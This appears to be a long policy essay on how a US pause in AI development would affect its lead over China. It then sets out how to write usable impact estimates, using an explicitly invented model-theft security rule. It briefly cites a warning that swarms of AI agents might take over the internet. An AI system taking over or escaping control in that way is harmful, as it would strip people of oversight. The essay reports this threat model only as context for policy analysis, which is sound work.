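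In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes seven of the paper's assumptions. The first is that AI smarter than almost all humans will arrive in 2028. In January 2025, Amodei expected it in 2026 or 2027, and Ding has been hearing since 2017 that such AI is two years away.

Ding also disputes the claim that an army could deploy a new AI capability in "weeks, not years". He studied more than ten earlier technologies of similar breadth and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communications and logistics. If AI takes ten years to affect national power, export controls look worse, because they give China time and a reason to build its own chip industry.

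He doubts that China would win on adoption if its models were nearly as good as American ones, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. He objects to having only two scenarios and thinks others are more likely, though he doesn't say what they are. He thinks the line between American and Chinese AI is less clear than the paper assumes, and points out that the American company Perplexity offers its customers a Chinese model. He concedes that Beijing might well get first access to a dangerous model built in China. But he isn't convinced that a large American lead makes AI safer, and warns that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation on safety.

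Ding's evidence on slow adoption is good, and it counts against treating a few months' lead in models as a military advantage. His joke about the moving date has held up less well. A reader commented that he barely considered whether AI could speed up its own development, and by September Amodei (2026) was reporting in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it had done so, making progress drastically faster since about the summer. Amodei is not a neutral source, but neither he nor Ding gives a probability that the other could dispute.

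### How far behind China is

In May, Anthropic put American models "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones. In his second essay on pacing, at the end of November, Amodei thought the lead was rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The research group Epoch, cited by ChinaTalk, found that Chinese models had trailed by about seven months on average. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often hold their best models back for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out, so the ChinaTalk article would add about two months to that gap.

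These estimates agree fairly well, but they describe the gap while American companies were developing AI as fast as they could. Two explanations fit a steady gap of seven months. Chinese labs might be making their own discoveries at the American pace, having started later, or they might be copying whatever American labs did seven months ago. If the United States stopped, Chinese labs would overtake it under the first explanation but run out of things to copy under the second. Measuring the gap more precisely wouldn't tell us which explanation is right. This is again the difference between seeing and doing, because Epoch has observed Chinese labs while American labs kept advancing, and the president needs to know what Chinese labs would do if he stopped the American ones.

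ChinaTalk says Chinese labs are "drafting" behind American ones, as a cyclist rides close behind another to save energy. Drafting includes distillation, buying training data cheaply a few months after American labs paid full price, and learning which techniques work. The article cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, that the leading American labs should be about 13 months ahead because they have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. IFP estimates that distillation lets the Chinese labs make up 6.5 of those months.

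IFP's estimate comes closer to addressing China's response, because it concerns what Chinese labs would lack without American models to learn from. IFP calibrated it on scarce evidence, including experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### Six months' halt with an eight-month lead

Suppose that American companies lead by eight months and then make no progress for a fixed time. If we measure the lead in months of progress at the normal pace,

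Lead after the halt = lead before − (China's speed × length of the halt)

If the United States halts for six months and China continues at full speed, the US lead falls to 8 − 6 = 2 months. If Chinese labs slow to 40 percent of their normal speed because they have less to copy, the lead falls to 8 − (0.4 × 6) = 5.6 months. The table repeats the calculation for longer halts. A negative number means China is ahead.

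| Length of the halt | Lead if China keeps full speed | Lead if China slows to 40% | Speed at which China draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 months | 5.6 months | 133% |
| 12 months | −4 months | 3.2 months | 67% |
| 24 months | −16 months | −1.6 months | 33% |

Chinese labs would have to speed up by a third to catch up within six months. Whether the United States would still be ahead after a one-year halt depends on how China responds. The same figures apply to some partial slowdowns. For example, if the United States ran at half speed for two years while China kept full speed, the US lead would shrink by 12 months, the same as in a one-year halt.

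### Would Chinese labs keep their speed?

mtslive's *America First* points out a tension in what some American companies and officials say. If Chinese progress depends on copying American models, as they complain, then slowing those models might slow everyone, and no treaty would be needed. The author of the post calls this speculation and would like to know how much of each Chinese release depends on American models. ChinaTalk reaches a firmer conclusion. Restricting the computing power or methods of American labs would cost them part of their lead but probably not all of it. If labs kept building and just released their models later, the true gap would probably hold or even widen, because Chinese labs would have less to copy.

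The best reply is that a lab eight months behind still has eight months of American progress to copy. During a six-month halt, it could keep training on existing models' answers and buying last year's data at a discount, so the lack of new American models might barely slow it until the halt was nearly over. If Chinese labs moved at full speed until they drew level and only then slowed to 40 percent, a one-year halt would leave them 1.6 months ahead, instead of 3.2 months behind as the table shows.

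Their speed could also rise above 100 percent. Beijing might treat an American halt as an opportunity and spend more. If AI does much of the work of improving AI, a Chinese lab that reached the level where the American labs had stopped might accelerate as they had been doing. Kumari also describes techniques Chinese labs have developed to get more out of limited computing power. ChinaTalk calls some of them legendary, though it expects labs with more chips to make more such discoveries.

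For a six-month halt, it seems safer to assume that China would keep developing AI at full speed, and the United States would still be slightly ahead. China's dependence on American models matters more for a halt of a year or two, for which there is also the least evidence.

Attempts to stop distillation may show how much Chinese labs depend on American models. Anthropic says its early results suggest that hiding its models' reasoning, along with other safeguards, has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If that is right and distillation was narrowing the gap between American and Chinese models by six months, the gap should widen noticeably during 2027. If it stays at seven months, either the distillers have found a way around the safeguards or Chinese labs needed American models less than IFP thought. If the safeguards work, the United States would have a longer lead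 and could slow down for longer before China caught up. But the case for slowing down alone would be weaker, because Chinese labs that can no longer copy American models would lose less when American labs slow down.

### What the calculation leaves out

If someone stole the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the best American model, the American lead could end in a day, however fast Chinese labs were moving. A halt could make theft less likely if companies used the time to improve their security. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for delaying its next model.

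Chip supply probably matters more than anything else the calculation omits. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, cites IFP projections of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at the usual rate, it would add 10 times as much, and if it also let companies sell advanced chips to China, only about twice as much. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If every tenfold increase in the advantage adds the same amount of lead, falling from ten times to twice would eventually shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months. That is more than a six-month halt would shorten it, even if China never slowed down.

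The calculation also leaves out the chance that China would choose to slow down, and it treats all months of progress as equal. An official could still use it to write something better than the claims in the first table, such as this example with invented probabilities: "If American companies train no model more capable than today's best for six months, and chip controls stay as they are, we expect their lead to fall from about eight months to between two and six months. We put the chance that a Chinese model is then the world's most capable at 10 percent, compared with 3 percent without a halt. We have low confidence in these figures because nobody has seen how Chinese labs behave when American progress stops."

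### Alexander's arithmetic for safety rules

Most proposed safety rules would cost far less than a halt. The main bills in 2025 required the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. Scott Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten that year that a company would spend about $25 million on such tests, at most 0.1 percent of the $25 billion or more that training the next big model might cost. People at AI labs told him that staff time and delay would bring the total nearer to 1 percent, and he allowed another 1 percent for the next round of rules. At a combined 2 percent, a country that could have trained a model 10 times as large as China's best could still train one about 9.8 times as large.

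On his own conversion of computing power into time, that is a loss of three to six days.

He considers the possibility that he is wrong by a factor of ten and that there are ten such rules. Together they would multiply costs by about 2.6 (1.1 multiplied by itself ten times) and set the United States back 5 to 10 months, which he accepts could decide a close race. He also thinks it is too early to know whether safety rules would shrink the American lead at all. Rules that make companies guard their models better also keep out Chinese spies, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle.

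The argument seems right about the rules it covers. It doesn't show that slowing down would have little downside, because making training slightly more expensive is different from halting it. Alexander says that most people who want a pause want a mutual one. He also thinks China is more likely to win by putting AI to work in factories and drones than by building the best model, so he worries more about regulations that discourage ordinary businesses from using AI than about safety tests.

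### "An extra year or two"

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that if slowing down gave companies "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities, and they used the time to make AI safer, they "could greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong. He does not estimate in that passage how much time his plan would gain or how much the risk would fall. He does claim that coordinated pacing would preserve the American lead.

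It is hard to see how the United States could gain that year or two alone. His own rule is that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, and he later put that lead at six to 12 months at most. According to Kumari, he believes that tighter chip controls and better security could widen the lead over the next three to five years. But the extra lead would come too late for the danger he described in September, when he warned that a swarm of AI agents might be capable of taking over the internet within six to 12 months.

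At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed a legal speed limit on AI that builds its successors. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. We can learn little about China from that delay, because Anthropic's American rivals can still extend the national lead.

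Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that dangerous models are six generations away. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The longer waits would provide Amodei's extra year, but they would also exceed an eight-month lead, so Amodei's law could break his own rule if Chinese labs continued at full speed. The real delay would be shorter because companies could continue research with their older models while they waited.

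Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks even that is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, longer than any plausible lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China proved determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

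His plan depends on how much a pause would raise the chance of a deal. A six-month halt would shrink the American lead by up to six months. For an official who values a deal ten times as much as those six months, the halt is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a deal by at least 10 percentage points. An official who thinks Beijing would just use the time to catch up should estimate an increase near zero.

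### Washington and Beijing

Neither government welcomed Amodei's September plan. Trump said the United States couldn't afford to lose to China and called the safety warnings a "sick conspiracy", according to Mint's *'Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI'*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion, because the plan calls for both cooperation and tighter limits on China's chips.

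How people word the claim that China would overtake the United States may affect China's response. In a reader's letter to the Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci argues that Beijing is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". He cites research in which describing an adversary negatively made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, though he admits that the research didn't study leaders. China is also having its own debate about whether it can prioritize safety, and Astral Codex Ten suggests that if the United States took safety seriously, this might strengthen the people in China who want more of it.

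After Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In his second essay, Amodei applauded the hotline and the White House's steps to encourage further cooperation.

A hotline would not slow AI development. Kumari says the agreements Amodei has in mind range from bans on particular dangerous uses, through shared testing and a global standards body, to limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei expects a broad limit on the pace of AI to be much harder to agree on, because the temptation to cheat could be enormous. If a Chinese lab has an accident like the one at Hugging Face, whether Beijing uses the hotline will be better evidence of how it would respond to American restraint than any estimate of the gap.

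## Writing an estimate that a decision-maker can use

An official who wants AI companies to guard their models better against theft might write, "Without a security rule, a leading AI model might be stolen." This invented sentence doesn't specify the thief, the rule or a deadline, and it would be true even if the rule had no effect on theft. Many real sentences are no better.

The form below turns the sentence into an impact estimate. Its contents are invented too.

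| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actions compared | From 1 July 2027, the US government requires developers of the most capable models to keep the weights on isolated machines and let outside testers attack them twice a year. Otherwise, companies keep their present voluntary protections. |
| Outcome and deadline | By 30 June 2029, an outsider obtains the full weights of one of the five most capable American models without permission. |
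| Probability with each action | 10% without the rule, 6% with it |
| Difference and range | The rule lowers the probability by 4 percentage points. We are 90% certain that the reduction is between 1 and 8 points. |
| Baseline assumptions | Without the rule, companies improve their security only slightly. |
| Kind of evidence | Judgments of six security specialists, informed by past break-ins. Nobody has compared companies with and without these protections. |
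| Confidence | Low |
| Strongest dissent | One specialist expects a reduction of only 1 point, because the likeliest thieves are foreign intelligence services that the rule wouldn't stop. |
| Author's interests | Our office would enforce the rule and get a larger budget. |
| What would change the estimate | If testers broke into companies that already follow the rule as often as into others, we would put the reduction below 3 points. |

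A minister with only a minute could read a shorter version: "Six specialists think the rule would lower the chance that someone steals a leading model by mid-2029 from 10 percent to 6 percent. We are 90 percent certain that the reduction is between 1 and 8 percentage points, but we have little evidence beyond their judgment."

### Filling in the harder fields

Companies have their own reasons to protect models worth billions of dollars, so they may add protections even without the rule. If they would adopt half of the rule's protections anyway, the 10 percent is too high and the form overstates the rule's effect. The baseline assumptions need their own field so that a reader can object to them.

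The range describes the difference between the two branches, and the author can't get it by subtracting one branch's range from the other's. Suppose the chance of theft could be 4 to 20 percent without the rule and 2 to 14 percent with it. Subtracting the extremes gives anything from a 10-point increase to an 18-point reduction. But much of the uncertainty is about how hard thieves are trying, and more effort raises both probabilities, so specialists can be surer of the difference than of either probability.

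Averaging the six specialists' estimates would hide that one of them expects a reduction of 1 point. Her view is worth a sentence of its own because she gives a reason the minister can ask about, and because RAND's doubts about stopping the most capable state attackers support it.

The field for the author's interests is the least common. *Risk management in the use of published statistical results for policy decisions* (Ermini Leaf, 2024) compares policy research to the used-car market, where buyers who can't recognize a good car won't pay a good car's price. In the paper's example, an official would act on a researcher's 95 percent intervals if they contained the truth at least 90 percent of the time. One careful researcher's intervals meet that standard, but the official can't tell her from her colleagues, whose intervals contain the truth only 80 percent of the time on average, so he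 rejects her policy too.

Ermini Leaf's remedy is for researchers to guarantee the policy's outcome and pay if it fails. This would work poorly for the security rule. If the office promised to pay $1 million in the event of a theft under the rule, it would expect to pay $60,000 if its estimate was right and $100,000 if the rule was useless. The $40,000 difference is unlikely to outweigh a larger budget. A guarantee on the rule's cost would be more practical, since auditors can add up what companies spent. Where a guarantee is impractical, disclosing the office's interest at least warns readers that it is more likely to exaggerate the reduction than to understate it.

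### A break-even probability of three points

Suppose that the rule costs $1.5 billion over the two years and that a theft would do $50 billion of damage. The break-even probability is the change in probability at which the rule's expected benefit equals its cost:

change in probability × $50 billion = $1.5 billion

The change is therefore 1.5 / 50 = 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

| Reduction in the chance of theft | Expected damage prevented | Net benefit |
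|---|---|---|
| 1 point | $0.5 billion | −$1.0 billion |
| 3 points | $1.5 billion | 0 |
| 4 points | $2.0 billion | +$0.5 billion |
| 8 points | $4.0 billion | +$2.5 billion |

The central estimate of 4 points favors the rule. A minister who had to decide today and cared only about expected costs and benefits should adopt it. But the range also includes reductions too small to break even, so someone who accepts every entry in the form could still be wrong to support the rule.

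More evidence is worth buying only if it could change the decision. The minister would adopt the rule whether the reduction was 4 points or 8, so a study that only distinguished between those two would not help her decide. She needs to know whether the reduction is below 3 points. To simplify the specialists' views, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the reduction is 1 point, a 65 percent chance that it is 4 and a 15 percent chance that it is 8, which averages 4. Knowing the true figure would prevent a $1 billion loss in the first case and change nothing in the others. Perfect information is therefore worth 20 percent of $1 billion, or $200 million, and no study can be worth more.

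A realistic study would be worth less than a perfect one. The government could hire one team to attack both companies that already follow most of the rule and companies that don't. Suppose the team would report little benefit 70 percent of the time if the true reduction were 1 point, and 10 percent of the time if it were larger. After such a report, the expected reduction would be about 2.4 points, and the minister would drop the rule. Allowing for misleading reports, the study is worth about $70 million, so she should buy it if it costs $10 million.

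She probably shouldn't wait for the test, though. If costs and benefits arrive evenly over the two years, a three-month delay gives up an eighth of the rule's expected net benefit, or about $63 million, which is roughly what the test is worth. She would do better to adopt the rule and run the test in its first months, as long as she could still repeal the rule and save most of the cost.

A better estimate of the baseline, the chance of theft without the rule, might also be worth getting. If the rule prevents two-fifths of thefts whatever the baseline is, it breaks even at a baseline of 7.5 percent. Records of past theft attempts at the companies could show whether the current estimate of 10 percent is far too high.

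### Advice from food safety and the EU's AI code

*Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) tells staff at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks for the European Union, how to report an uncertain estimate. They should specify the outcome, place, period and any conditions. If the scientists gave a number, communicators shouldn't replace it with a word, and if they use both, the number should come first. They should avoid "about" and "up to", because readers interpret these differently, and give no more precision than the evidence justifies, usually one or two significant figures.

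Every range should have a probability attached. Without one, readers can't tell whether "1 to 8 points" is the spread of six opinions or a range that almost certainly contains the true value. Hart and colleagues also want a central estimate beside the range, because some readers focus on its ends. In one experiment they cite, 22 percent of people focused on the highest risk in a range. A supporter of the security rule might remember the 8 and an opponent the 1. Hart and colleagues prefer the term "central estimate" to "best estimate" because "best" might lead people to focus too much on that value.

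They also recommend absolute figures over relative ones. "The rule prevents 40 percent of thefts" and "the rule lowers the chance of theft by 4 points" describe the same estimate, but the first sounds much more impressive. If the scientists can't give a probability, they should say so.

EFSA's advice to express certainty about the more likely outcome when writing for general readers suits the security rule badly. Here the more likely outcome is that nobody steals a model, so the minister would read that the office is 90 percent certain of this without the rule and 94 percent certain with it. Both figures sound reassuring, and the 4-point difference looks trivial. The advice makes more sense for a notice about one food risk than for a comparison of two actions. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence was limited and that some of their guidance relies on judgment.

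The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers model theft directly. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers of the most advanced models who sign the Code estimate the probability and severity of each major risk. They may use numbers, words or both. The chapter's examples include a single label such as "moderate", a pair such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", and ranges of percentages and euros.

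Only the numerical format would help with the security rule, because many people would call both a 10 percent and a 6 percent chance "unlikely". A company could spend its share of the $1.5 billion, lower its risk from 10 percent to 6 percent, and still report the same risk as before.

The Code requires more for some of the form's other fields. Companies must explain their assumptions, compare the risk with and without their protections, and list the foreseeable conditions under which their case for going ahead would no longer hold. They must also attach any available reports from outside evaluators, which could supply the dissent. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin that accounts for, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been. For example, suppose a company accepts up to an 8 percent chance of theft and estimates the chance at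 6 percent. If its past estimates were typically 3 percentage points too low, it should plan for 9 percent and improve its security before proceeding.

### Numbers, words and trust

Officials may worry that the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this, with 5,780 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Everyone who read about unemployment saw an estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. Some also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

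Across the three topics, people who saw no mention of uncertainty rated their trust in the number at 4.52 out of 7 on average. Those who saw a range averaged 4.31, a difference that could be due to chance, and those who got the verbal statement averaged 3.51. The table combines the four online experiments and shows how much each format changed trust, in standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

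| | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The fifth experiment involved 1,531 readers of a BBC News website article on the job market. Some versions of the article gave the unemployment rate as 3.9 percent, and one added the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The range made readers see the figure as less certain, but it had no measurable effect on their trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

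These results are encouraging for anyone who has to publish a range. The comparison with words is a little unfair, since "somewhat higher or lower" gives readers much less information than two numbers do. But officials write such sentences, and they evidently lose more trust by doing so than by giving a range, though neither format increased trust.

Two findings are relevant to how the range is presented. In the third experiment, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, and some saw a range of 17,000 to 215,000. Relative to its central estimate, that range is about as wide as 1 to 8 points around 4. Trust in the number fell significantly when the range appeared alone, but not when it appeared beside the central estimate. In the second experiment, halving or doubling the range's width did not clearly change how uncertain people thought the number was. So a minister may react to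 "1 to 8 points" much as she would to "3 to 5 points", although the first leaves the decision open and the second supports the rule. Writing the break-even probability next to the range would help her see the difference.

All the numbers in these experiments were about the past or present. Van der Bles and colleagues acknowledge that people may find uncertainty about the future harder to deal with, and none of their participants read an estimate of what a policy would change. In the fourth experiment, on migration, people's political attitudes affected how much they trusted the figure but not how they reacted to the uncertainty. This gives some hope that political attitudes also won't affect how people react to uncertainty in estimates about contested policies.

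### Does the form make guesses look like measurements?

Critics can object that the form makes six people's guesses look more authoritative than they are. Rounding would reduce the false precision, but it wouldn't fix the rest of the problem. Someone will multiply 4 points by $50 billion, subtract the cost and announce that the rule saves the country $500 million. The headline will leave out the "low" confidence rating, just as the caveats disappeared from the claim that lockdown saved 3.1 million lives.

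The form can only partly prevent this. The author can mention the kind of evidence in the same sentence as the number, as the short version above does with "six specialists think". The office can refuse to publish the $500 million figure without its range, from a loss of $1 billion to a gain of $2.5 billion. If the specialists have no basis for a number, the office can follow EFSA and call the assessment inconclusive.

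The minister still has to decide. If she adopts the rule because of these costs and benefits, she is betting that it lowers the chance of theft by at least 3 percentage points, even if nobody wrote down a probability. An office that can't estimate the reduction can still give her this break-even figure and ask whether she believes the rule would achieve it. This is more honest than saying "might be stolen", which she has no way to question and which also carries authority when it comes from a security agency.

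### Plans that work across scenarios

Another objection is that theft of an AI model is too unfamiliar for anyone to assign it probabilities. Planners call this deep uncertainty, when experts can't agree on the probabilities or even on how events would unfold. Then a robust plan, one that turns out acceptably in every plausible scenario, may be better than the plan with the highest expected benefit.

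For example, the government could pass a narrower rule that only limits who can copy the weights. Suppose this rule costs $0.4 billion and achieves 40 percent of the full rule's reduction. The columns show the net benefit for three possible effects of the full rule.

| | 1 point | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow rule | −$0.2 billion | +$0.4 billion | +$1.2 billion |
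| Full rule | −$1.0 billion | +$0.5 billion | +$2.5 billion |

The narrow rule does $0.1 billion worse than the full rule in the middle scenario but loses $0.8 billion less in the worst, so a minister who distrusts all the probabilities could sensibly choose it. The objection also exposes a weakness in the form above, which compares only two actions and so could not have led to a recommendation of the third.

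But robust planning still requires judgments about probability. Whoever chose these three columns left out a scenario in which the rule makes theft easier, perhaps because every company has to install the same flawed software. They presumably thought it too unlikely. The minister also has to define "acceptable". If she can't accept any loss, she should pass no rule. If she uses the minimax-regret rule that Manski discusses, she should pass the full rule, because it falls short of the best choice by at most $1 billion, while the narrow rule can fall short by $1.3 billion. The form would be more useful with a table like this attached, because the minister could see how her decision would turn out if the central estimate was wrong.

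She could also prepare for a theft. At a conference session described by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), the former homeland security official Juliette Kayyem argued that disaster managers should measure success by the harm they avoid, because they often can't prevent the disaster. Preparations that cut the damage from a theft from $50 billion to $30 billion would help whether or not the rule worked. They would also raise the break-even probability to 5 points, so a government that had prepared well might no longer want the full rule based on the central estimate. Because each measure reduces the benefit of the other, an office that assessed them separately would overstate their combined benefit.

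### Recording the estimate before the decision

Once the government adopts the rule, nobody can observe what would have happened in those two years without it. Parts of the form can still be checked against later events if the office dates it and stores it where no one can reword it. The 6 percent can then be scored, but as with the epidemic forecasts, one result provides very little evidence about its accuracy.

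The office can learn more from other predictions. It can compare the $1.5 billion with what companies spent. It could also predict that 80 percent of companies will comply by the end of 2027, and that outside testers will reach the weights in a third of their attempts, down from half. If the testers still succeed half the time, the office should lower its 4-point estimate, even if no one has stolen the weights.

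An office that keeps all its forms can also check its calibration. If it files 200 forms over ten years and the probabilities for the chosen actions average 6 percent, about 12 of the outcomes should occur. If 30 do, the office has been underestimating risks, and readers should trust its other figures less. A good record is weaker evidence about those figures, because accuracy about what really happened didn't identify the better judges of altered histories in the FOCUS experiments.

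The office should also decide in advance how it will learn of a theft. Suppose the rule reduces the chance of theft from 10 percent to 6 percent, but companies notice only half of thefts without the rule and all of them with it. They would then report a theft 5 percent of the time without the rule and 6 percent with it, so the rule would appear to increase theft. The EU Code requires companies to report serious security breaches, including stolen weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved. The office can use these reports to score its estimates, but they will omit any thefts that companies don't notice.

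Estimates will also change. The European Commission expects companies to update reports on their most capable models at least every six months in most cases, and to record what changed and why. Recording the reason matters because readers tend to see a trend in any revision. Hart and colleagues cite research in which people thought an event with a 30 percent probability was less remote if the figure had risen from 20 percent than if it had fallen from 40. A revised form should therefore keep the old figure and explain what evidence changed it.

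Experts probably won't do any of this unless asked. Tetlock said at the Harvard session that well-known forecasters have little reason to give explicit numbers, since "the best they can do is tie" and they lose status if they are wrong. A minister who wants completed forms will have to ask for them before she decides, while her advisers still need her approval.
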